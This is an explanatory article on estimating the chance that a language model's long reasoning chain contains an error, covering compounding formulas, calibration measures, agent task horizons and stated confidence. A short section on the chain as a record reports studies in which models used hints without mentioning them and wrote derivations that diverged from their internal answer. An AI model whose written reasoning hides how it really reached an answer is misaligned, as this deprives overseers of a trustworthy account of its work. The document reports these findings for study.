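# Estimating the probability that a model's own long reasoning chain contains an error

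## What counts as an error and what is being estimated

A reasoning chain is the text of intermediate steps that an AI language model writes before its final answer. Current models write long chains for mathematics, science and programming, and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Anyone who acts on the answer therefore has reason to want to know the probability that the chain contains an error. Evidence for estimating this probability can come from the length of the chain, the model's stated confidence, repeated attempts at the same problem, automatic scores for single steps, or formal proof checks. An error in the chain and a wrong final answer are different events, often with quite different probabilities, so anyone making an estimate must first specify which event they mean.

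### Chains and steps

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the question and everything it has already written. Reasoning models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of working before they answer, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a similar guide to the Claude models, describes how the model uses this working to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. An early mistake can therefore affect everything after it, but the model can also catch it later.

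Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) distinguishes four ways to split a chain: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by markers that the model is told to insert, and by asking a model to do the splitting. Most researchers split at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that this works badly when a model uses few line breaks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *ProcessBench* with the 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems they collected for experts to check. Some solutions split into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs, so they had a language model put in new breaks before the experts started.

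The number of steps in a chain depends heavily on the method used to split it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used pattern rules to split 545 chains by one small model, on graduate-level science questions, and got about 62 steps per chain. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split chains more finely, sometimes within a sentence, and counted 456 steps on average for the model QwQ-32B on problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition. The models and questions also differ, so the splitting rule explains only part of the gap. But a per-step error rate (the probability that the next step is wrong, given that every earlier step was right) means little without the rule that defined the steps. Merging each pair of neighbouring steps roughly doubles the rate without changing the chance that the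 chain contains an error.

### Three kinds of error

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a paper on models that score each step of a chain, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) call a step wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. A chain is wrong if any step is wrong. Experts working for Zheng and colleagues looked for miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing conditions or justifications, and marked only the first error in each solution. Suppose a chain has x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra after that may be correct but use the wrong value, so it is unclear whether those later steps count as wrong. A false assumption made on purpose, as in a proof by contradiction, is not an error.

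A *chain error* occurs when at least one step is wrong, even if the model repairs it later. An *uncorrected error* is a chain error that the model never repairs and that the conclusion depends on. An *answer error* is a wrong final answer. As an example, a customer who buys 17 pens at $4 each and pays with $100 should get $32 in change.

| Chain and final answer | Chain error | Uncorrected error | Answer error |
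|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 4 = 68. 100 − 68 = 32. Answer: 32 | no | no | no |
| 17 × 4 = 64. Check: 40 + 28 = 68, so it is 68. 100 − 68 = 32. Answer: 32 | yes | no | no |
| 17 × 4 = 64. 100 − 64 = 36. Answer: 36 | yes | yes | yes |
| 17 × 4 = 64. 100 − 64 = 32. Answer: 32 | yes | yes | no |
| 17 × 4 = 68. 100 − 68 = 32. Answer: 23 | no | no | yes |

Right answers from bad working are common, even if the chain with "100 − 64 = 32", in which two slips cancel, looks contrived. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that reach a crucial result, or the answer itself, by a leap that human annotators could not connect to the earlier steps. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "flawed positive" as a chain whose answer matches the reference although at least one step is logically invalid. This definition covers both the repaired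 slip and the cancelling slips above. In three small or older models, 20–40% of right answers were flawed positives, as judged by another language model.

Separating harmless flaws from those the conclusion depends on takes more judgement, but it seems workable. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), two model judges independently graded 239 solutions with correct answers on a scale that makes this distinction. They agreed on 228, though this does not prove that either was right. Human experts also disagree, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed on whether there was an error or where the first one was. Estimating chain error is easier on such data than in practice, because the most disputed chains are missing.

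Which kind of error matters depends on how the output will be used. Someone who will act on a numerical answer cares about answer error, but a mathematician who wants a proof cares about uncorrected error, because the chain itself is the proof.

### From a flawed chain to a wrong answer

Call a chain *sound* if it has no chain error and *flawed* if it has one. The chance of a right answer then splits in two:

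P(answer right) = P(right | sound) × P(sound) + P(right | flawed) × P(flawed)

The counts from Zheng and colleagues show how it works. Of their 1,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, 406 were sound and 594 flawed. All of the sound ones had the right answer, and so did 94 of the flawed ones:

1 × 0.406 + (94/594) × 0.594 = 0.406 + 0.094 = 0.500

Errors appeared in 59% of the chains, and 50% of the answers were wrong. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, 76% of the chains had errors, again with 50% of the answers wrong. These percentages are not the base rates of flawed chains that a user should expect in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers and removed the rare cases (under 1%) in which experts found no error behind a wrong answer.

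The most important term is P(right | flawed). It was 16% in the MATH set, whose solutions averaged six or seven steps, and is probably higher for models that backtrack. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong steps in reasoning models' chains and found that 79.6% never fed into a final answer, 6.0% fed into a right one, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original step was right 64% of the time and the replacement was right 84% of the time. But these are shares of steps. A chain can contain many wrong steps, any of which could lead to a wrong answer, so 14.4% is not the probability that a flawed chain ends in a wrong answer.

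There is also evidence that models often fail to repair early errors. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first step is wrong, the final answer is usually wrong too. In that paper, the first step is everything before the word "Alternatively", where the model changes course, so it is closer to a whole first attempt than to a line of arithmetic. A wrong approach may be harder to recover from than a small slip.

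A model's accuracy on final answers is also a poor guide to whether its reasoning chains contain errors. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) sets engineering problems and recomputes the arithmetic shown in each response. In the benchmark's current version, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 0.987 on final answers and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 0.988. Yet among responses with correct answers, the check flags a calculation in 14.3% of Claude's and 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Part of that gap reflects how much arithmetic each model shows, and the check counts wrong rounding as an error. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags, but in a separate expert study, the check and a model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps behind correct answers.

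### The written chain as a record

All of these researchers examined text, which may not be the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model's strategies lie in the billions of computations behind each word. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from question to answer, one through the chain and one that bypasses it. A chain can look plausible even when the model bypassed it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took their answer from a hint in the question and never mentioned the hint in the chain.

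*Reasoning Theater* (2026) suggests that this happens more on easier questions. On these, probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) could predict the final answer almost from the start of the chain, long before a reader of the text could. On harder questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and improved gradually, which suggests that the written working contributed more. In one case from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the written derivation reached a value that matched none of the answer choices while the model was internally committed to a different answer.

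Someone who inspects only the text is therefore estimating the chance that the text contains an error. This is the right quantity for a proof, because a proof is judged by what is written. For a bare answer, it is indirect evidence, and it is weakest on easy questions. The finding that most wrong steps go unused is also limited to the text. Lee and colleagues traced the links between steps in the text, and these links matched poorly with the measured influence of one step on another inside the model.

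Many users do not see the chain. Anthropic returns either nothing or a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI offers summaries instead of the raw tokens. A summary can omit a wrong step or add one that was not in the chain.

### How to judge an estimate

A single estimate of 30% is hard to prove wrong, because it is compatible with the chain either containing an error or not. Judging an estimator requires a batch of chains, with someone having established which ones contain errors, and four measures are commonly used for this.

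*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express perfect calibration for confidence in an answer as P(answer right | confidence = p) = p. For errors in reasoning chains, perfect calibration means, for example, that 30% of the chains with an estimated 30% risk of error contain one.

*Expected calibration error* measures how far the estimates are from perfect calibration, which would score zero. It groups the estimates into bins and finds the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share of chains that are flawed. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size.

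The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the estimated risk and y is 1 for a flawed chain and 0 for a sound one. Lower scores are better.

*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed chain gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose three estimators assess the same ten chains, of which four are flawed.

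| Chains | Status | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | flawed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | flawed | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | sound | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 6 | sound | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | sound | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.24 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

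Estimator A gave five chains an error probability of 0.60, and three of them are flawed. It gave the other five 0.20, and one is flawed. Both probabilities match the share of flawed chains, so its calibration error is zero. Estimator B gave five chains 0.10, and four of them are flawed, a gap of 0.70. It gave the other five 0.02, and none is flawed, a gap of 0.02. The two groups are the same size, so its calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.36. This figure depends on the choice of bins, and with all ten chains in one bin it would be 0.34. For the AUROC, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a flawed and a sound chain. Estimator B ranks 20 pairs correctly and ties on 4. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

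B ranks the chains best but is by far the worst calibrated. Anyone who trusted its 10% estimates would accept a group in which four out of five chains are flawed. Replacing 0.10 with 0.80 and 0.02 with 0 reduces the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.08, while the AUROC stays at 0.92 because the order has not changed. Finding the right replacements requires labelled chains of the same kind, and many more than ten. No such replacement can improve C's ranking, because C is perfectly calibrated only by giving every chain the same probability, the base rate.

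The most important measure depends on how the estimate will be used. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) uses reliability scores to weight votes among repeated attempts at one problem, so only the ranking within that problem matters for its purpose. The paper computes AUROC for each problem separately and then averages the results, because a score can raise a pooled AUROC merely by separating hard problems from easy ones. It also cites earlier results in which the best-calibrated signal improved voting the least. A reviewer with a single chain and limited time, however, needs the probability itself to be accurate to decide whether checking the chain is worth the time.

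### A chain of 500 steps

The running example is a chain of 500 steps with a per-step error rate of 0.1%. The length is realistic, since QwQ-32B averages 456 steps on AIME problems. The rate is an assumption, chosen to look reassuring. If it is constant along the chain, the chance of at least one wrong step is about 39%.

Calculating the chance of a wrong answer requires two more numbers. Suppose sound chains give the right answer 99% of the time and flawed ones 60%, because the model corrects many of its errors or never uses them. Then P(answer right) = 0.99 × 0.61 + 0.60 × 0.39, or about 84%, so the chance of a wrong answer is 16%. If flawed chains gave the right answer only 16% of the time, as in the MATH solutions, the chance of a wrong answer would be 34%, with the same 500 steps and the same error rate.

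## Estimating from the length of the chain

The length of a chain and its per-step error rate are enough to estimate the chance that it contains an error. In the running example, 500 steps at 0.1% gave 39%. The length is easy to count, but the error rate is usually a guess, and it may change along the chain or differ between questions. Models also correct some of their errors. Each of these factors can change the estimate substantially.

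### The compounding formula

Call the per-step error rate e and the number of steps n. The first step is right with probability 1 − e. If it is right, the second is also right with probability 1 − e, so both are right with probability (1 − e)². Over the whole chain:

P(no chain error) = (1 − e)^n

For the running example this comes to 0.606, hence the 39%.

The risk is at most n × e, so someone who tolerates a risk d can accept chains of up to d/e steps (the *safe length*). When e is small, (1 − e)^n is close to exp(−ne), so half of all chains contain an error at a length of about ln 2 / e, or 0.69/e, steps (the *half-success length*).

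| Per-step error rate | Safe length for a 5% risk | Half-success length | Risk at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 69 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 693 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 6,931 | 5% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general formula: a model with step accuracy p achieves a success rate of at least s on chains of up to ln s / ln p steps. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a small gain on a single-step test, makes the chain length at which the model succeeds half the time about ten times longer. The derivation assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself.

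The formula also gives the highest per-step error rate that a chain of a given length can have. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, put this limit at 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N) for N steps and a tolerated failure probability δ. More simply, any rate below δ/N is low enough. A chain of 500 steps with a 5% tolerance therefore needs a rate of at most about 0.01%, or one wrong step in 10,000.

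Over 500 steps, small differences in e change the risk a great deal. A rate of 0.03% gives a 14% risk of error, and 0.3% gives 78%. Someone who knows the rate only to within a factor of three in either direction can say very little about whether such a chain contains an error.

### Repaired slips

The formula counts every chain error, including those the model later corrects. Suppose the model corrects nine in ten of its errors, continues at the same error rate afterward, and reaches a conclusion that depends on every error it leaves in place. Uncorrected errors then occur at a rate of 0.01% per step, and the chance of at least one in 500 steps is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%, while the chance of a chain error is still 39%.

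If the model repaired only half of its slips, the chance of an uncorrected error would be 22%. The earlier assumption that 60% of flawed chains reach the right answer corresponds to repairing about two-thirds of the slips.

The repair rate of nine in ten is only an assumption, and models probably repair some kinds of slip more often than others. For example, if the 0.1% consists of arithmetic slips at 0.09%, of which the model repairs 95%, and wrong approaches at 0.01%, of which it repairs 20%, the chance of an uncorrected error is about 6%. Nearly two-thirds of that chance comes from the wrong approaches, although they make up only a tenth of the slips. An average repair rate from a sample of mostly arithmetic slips would not show this. The estimate also depends on whether models notice their own slips at all, which experiments on error search can test.

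### Which error rate the formula needs

Many critics of the formula object that steps are not independent. This is true, but the formula does not need independence. By the chain rule of probability,

P(no chain error) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where eᵢ is the chance that step i is wrong given that every earlier step was right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make this point in their proof, and Liu and colleagues use the same argument. The product is exact however strongly the steps depend on one another. If the conditional rates are all equal, it reduces to (1 − e)^n.

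People often measure a different rate, the share of all steps that are wrong. This share includes the steps after the first error, which don't affect whether the chain contains an error. Suppose an auditor checks 20 chains of 500 steps each. Twelve have no errors. The other eight have five wrong steps each, and the first wrong step comes at step 200 on average.

- The share of wrong steps is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. In the formula, this predicts that 87% of chains are flawed.
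- The conditional rate counts only first errors, and only the steps up to and including them. There are 8 first errors in 12 × 500 + 8 × 200 = 7,600 steps, a rate of 0.105%. This predicts that 41% of chains are flawed.

The true share is 40%, so an auditor estimating a rate for this formula can stop reading each chain at its first error, as the experts working for Zheng and colleagues did.

This also settles most of a dispute about whether dependence between steps makes long chains more or less reliable. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks with tools, argues that dependence lowers success because a confused agent tends to stay confused. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors cluster, so failures are rarer than (1 − e)^n implies. Both papers describe the same tendency for one error to lead to others,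 but they disagree about its effect because they hold different things fixed.

Take two steps, each wrong 10% of the time. If they are independent, both are right 81% of the time. If they always fail together, both are right 90% of the time. At a fixed average rate, then, clustering makes error-free chains more common. For chains of any length,

share of flawed chains = (average number of wrong steps per chain) ÷ (average number of wrong steps per flawed chain)

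At an average error rate of 0.1% per step, a 500-step chain contains an average of 0.5 wrong steps. If wrong steps come in groups of five, 10% of chains contain an error, compared with 39% if errors are independent.

If the conditional rate is fixed instead, further errors after the first don't change the chance of an error-free chain. Those later errors can still make recovery harder, and the best reading of Khanal and colleagues' argument is that an agent that persists in a mistake repairs fewer errors and so completes fewer tasks. But the two-step example shows that their stronger claim, that positive correlation makes failure exponentially more likely than independence does, is wrong when the average rate is fixed.

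Errors can also cluster because some questions are harder than others. If half of the chains have an error rate of 0.02% and half have 0.18%, the average is still 0.1%, and the share of flawed chains falls only slightly, from 39% to 34%. But the risk for a single chain is 10% on the easier questions and 59% on the harder ones.

### Error rates that rise along the chain

A constant rate is the assumption with the most evidence against it. Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state. In the main one, the model has to turn one arrangement of 8 to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they fitted a per-step error rate that starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points a step. The chance of no error in n steps is then at most

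exp(−0.02n − 0.001 × n(n + 1)/2)

At 50 steps the exponent is −1 − 1.275, which gives 10%. A constant 2% would give 36%.

| Steps | Constant 2% | Rising rate | GPT-4o's measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 36% | 10% | under 10% beyond this depth |

The chain length with a 50% chance of success falls from about 35 steps to 22. The length with a 5% risk of error barely changes from about two and a half steps, because the error rate has hardly risen by that point.

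Guo and colleagues fitted the curve to these results, so the close match in the table is expected. A constant rate above 2% would also fit better than the one shown, although their statistical test rejects any constant rate. A more serious problem is that they count steps as the fewest swaps that solve the puzzle, and a puzzle that needs 50 swaps is harder to plan than one that needs 10. Part of the rise in the error rate may therefore reflect difficulty rather than a step's position in the chain. They acknowledge that they estimated the rates from overall success and did not measure them on chains whose earlier steps were all correct. They attribute the rise to the model's attention spreading over a growing text, but the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of it.

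Sinha and colleagues removed the planning altogether. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. First-turn accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in later turns.

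To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it somewhat. Accuracy after an error-free history is the conditional rate that the formula needs, and for models with more than 200 billion parameters it was almost perfect. When the researchers put mistakes into the history, accuracy fell further, including in larger models. By the argument above, this second effect cannot change the chance of an error-free chain, but it does lead to more errors in a chain that already has one.

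Models trained to reason before answering did not show the second effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct answers. This does not establish that errors within a reasoning chain are harmless to later steps. In that experiment, the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, whereas an error at step 40 of a single chain is still in the context at step 41.

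In another test, the models received many words at once and had to return the total. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every word is a step, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01% per step. This rate excludes errors the model corrected along the way, because the test scored only the final total. A model can in principle also add numbers in parallel, so the test doesn't purely measure consecutive steps. GPT-4o's 2% error rate on the swapping puzzles is about 200 times as high. These are different models on different tasks, and all of them are now old, but the gap shows how inaccurate an estimate can be if it uses an error rate from another model or task.

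When the error rate varies only moderately from step to step, the chance of no error is close to exp(−total), where the total is the sum of the rates over all the steps. If the rate in the running example rises evenly from 0.1% to 0.3%, the average is 0.2%, the total is 1, and the chance of a chain error is 63%.

### A few hard steps

Error rates can also differ sharply between steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for two puzzles and had them carry out each move in a separate call, seeing only the current position. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step for up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of pieces swap places on a line, most steps had an error rate near zero, but on larger boards a few exceeded 50% for o4-mini and GPT-5.2. Different models failed on largely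 different steps. Majority voting over repeated attempts did not help on the high-error steps, because the model kept making the same mistake.

Uneven error rates across the steps of a chain lower the chance that the chain is error-free. The 500 steps in the running example have 0.5 expected errors in total. If every step is equally likely to fail, the chance of no error is 61%. If one step fails half the time and the others never fail, the chance is 50%. Variation between chains has the opposite effect and, at the same average error rate, makes error-free chains more common.

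If a few steps carry all the risk, the length of the chain tells the user little. Another 500 easy steps would change nothing. Arbuzov and colleagues build their reply to the compounding argument on this idea. They divide the tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which are nearly always right:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

In some studies, only 5–10% of tokens are key. But if that share stays constant as the chain grows, the probability of an error-free chain still decays exponentially with length. Suppose that 50 of the 500 steps are key, with an error rate of 1% each, and that the rest are always right. The risk of an error is 39%, as before. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key steps grows more slowly than the chain does.

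| Growth in key steps | Key steps in a chain of 1,000 | Chance of a chain error |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 100 | 63% |
| With the square root of length | 71 | 51% |
| None | 50 | 39% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise slower growth, and perhaps a ceiling, since even a book-length argument might involve a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for a proof with long stretches of routine algebra, but less so for a long calculation in which every line depends on the one before. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that their curves are not fitted to data. Their argument is also about tokens, and applying it to lines of reasoning needs separate evidence.

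The Checkers Jumping experiments show another reason why a constant error rate can be too pessimistic. When a model predicted eight moves in a row and got the first one right, its later moves were more likely to be correct. The effect was strong in GPT-5.2 and weaker in o4-mini. A correct first move can indicate that the model is on an easy stretch, and it may also help the model get later moves right.

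### Success on longer tasks

Studies of agents show how success changes with the length of the whole task. They measure whether the final result is right, so they provide evidence about uncorrected errors, not chain errors.

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and concluded that success falls faster than compounding predicts. They assume that medium tasks take twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many, so a model that completes a share p of short tasks should complete p² of medium tasks and p⁴ of long ones. In the two comparisons they report, Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks against a predicted 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of medium tasks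 against a predicted 28.6%.

Applying the same assumption to all ten models gives a different result.

| Task length | Average success | Average prediction from compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.3% | (starting point) |
| Medium | 59.8% | 62% |
| Long | 50.5% | 46% |
| Very long | 52.1% | 46% or less |

For eight of the ten models, success is slightly below the prediction on medium tasks and above it on long tasks. Success is slightly higher on very long tasks than on long ones, which no version of compounding predicts. The averages do not support faster-than-geometric decay.

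They do not establish slower decay either, because the step counts are too uncertain. The time a task takes a human is evidently a poor substitute for the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task of 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest groups, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

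The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *time horizon* is a half-success length measured in human work, meaning the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on mostly software tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Under the compounding formula, each doubling of the horizon halves the number of failures per hour of work.

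A safe length calculated from such a figure is probably much too long if the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, a 27-hour horizon would imply a 5% risk at about two hours. A constant rate would also imply that the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. In February 2026, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 1 hour 3 minutes for 80% success and 14.5 hours for 50%, a ratio of only 7%. Success drops early and then declines slowly, as one would expect if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty.

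The horizons are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates about 12 hours for the same model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test contains few very long tasks. Even the lower bound would put the 80% length at 1.7 hours under a constant rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in a reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

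These data don't directly help a user who needs 99% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Whether a longer chain is a warning sign

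Wrong answers do tend to come with longer chains. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which incorrect responses contained 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often, on difficult benchmarks including AIME. This looks like compounding, but harder questions produce both longer chains and more errors, so the same pattern can appear when length has no effect at all. Suppose a model answers an easy and a hard question 100 times each:

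| | Short chains flawed | Long chains flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Hard question | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Both together | 15 of 100 (15%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

On each question, long and short chains are equally likely to contain an error, but in the combined data, long chains are almost four times as likely to contain one. Length would still help someone who knows nothing about the question, because it indicates difficulty, but it would not help in choosing between two attempts at the same question. To separate the two uses, a researcher has to compare chains within each question, as Iwase and colleagues did with their reliability scores.

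Even among chains for the same question, a correlation between length and error would not show that extra steps cause errors. A model that has made an error may run into a contradiction and start again, which makes the chain longer. Extra steps can also be checks, which add chances to make an error but make it less likely that one goes uncorrected. A longer chain can therefore be more likely to contain an error and also more likely to end in the right answer.

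Changing the length deliberately gives better evidence of whether length itself affects accuracy. When Guo and colleagues encouraged their models to reason longer about the swapping puzzles, accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. When they told the models how many swaps the solution needed, accuracy rose by 3.6 to 6.9 points. More reasoning had little visible effect on these puzzles, but this may not hold for tasks that need less exact tracking.

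A single chain's length is most informative when compared with the lengths of the same model's other chains on the same question, or at least on similar questions. A 500-step proof is not concerning if the model usually needs 500 steps for such proofs and an audit has found few errors in them. A chain of that length is more suspicious if the model usually answers the question in 50 steps.

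## Asking the model how confident it is

A chain's length depends mostly on the question, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular attempt went wrong. The model that wrote the chain may be a better source of information, and the simplest way to use it is to ask how confident it is. *Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked. It is usually too high, by an amount that varies so much between tasks that a stated 90% means little until someone compares it with the model's accuracy on similar questions.

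### Ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence after it answers. Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models for a number from 0 to 100. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The method uses a few tokens and works with any model. The wording seems to matter little for reasoning models. Mei and colleagues also tried asking for confidence at every step and asking for five guesses with a confidence for each, but neither did much better than the plain question.

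A user with access to token probabilities can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability that the model assigns to "true". This takes one short extra call. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) describes an early study of this method by Kadavath and colleagues, in which models judged their own answers poorly at first and much better after seeing up to 20 examples. The main obstacle is that developers of closed reasoning models generally don't release token probabilities.

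Another measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Kumaran (2026) compared this with stated confidence in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In models that answered without reasoning first, answer probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In reasoning models it lost this advantage, and stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. A likely reason is that a reasoning model usually settles on its answer within the chain, so it writes that answer down with high probability whether or not it is right, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) noted in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

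The method that takes the most compute is to give the chain to a fresh instance of the model and ask how likely the answer is to be right. Mei and colleagues found that the wording of this request affects calibration. A neutral request made calibration slightly worse on average. A request to look for flaws improved it for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident and nearly doubled the share of its estimates between 90% and 95%. The improvements don't prove that the fresh instances found real flaws, because lowering every estimate also reduces an overconfident model's calibration error. Mei and colleagues measured that error, but not whether wrong answers got lower estimates than right ones.

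| Method | What the user needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number after the answer | Only the model's output | A few tokens |
| Probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Fresh instance reads the chain | The full chain, which many users cannot see | Reading the whole chain, plus new reasoning |

Researchers have mostly used these methods to estimate the chance that the answer is right rather than the chance that the chain is free of errors, and the experiments below all scored confidence against final answers. In the running example, the chain has a 39% chance of containing an error but only a 16% chance of ending in a wrong answer. A perfectly calibrated model would state 84% confidence in its answers on average over such chains. Someone checking a proof would have to ask the model about the steps instead.

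### Longer thinking and overconfidence

Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable or less. Yoon and colleagues conclude that it helps, as do Podolak and Verma (2025) in *Read Your Own Mind*. Mei and colleagues, Lacombe and colleagues, and Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, warn that longer reasoning can make models overconfident. The two sides used different models and questions, and often measured different things.

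| Study | Models | Questions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six open reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts | General knowledge, maths, other academic subjects | Calibration and ranking |
| Podolak and Verma | DeepSeek R1-32B | 270 questions, mostly facts and maths | Ranking only |
| Mei and colleagues | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five standard benchmarks | Calibration only |
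| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Climate and cancer statements | Match with experts' confidence labels |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama-3.1-8B | 47 trick questions | Calibration |

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. Their accuracy was almost the same (73% and 72%), so accuracy does not explain the difference. The researchers also cut reasoning chains short at regular intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each point. Calibration generally improved as the chain went on in reasoning models, but showed no consistent trend or got worse in non-reasoning models.

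To find out which part of the reasoning helps, they edited the chains and asked for the confidence again. Removing the alternatives and changes of course, leaving only a direct path to the answer, raised the calibration error from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing the passage in which the model explicitly considered its confidence raised the error only to 0.063. Forcing the model to continue by adding the word "Wait" brought no reliable gain. The benefit therefore seems to come from considering alternatives rather than from length.

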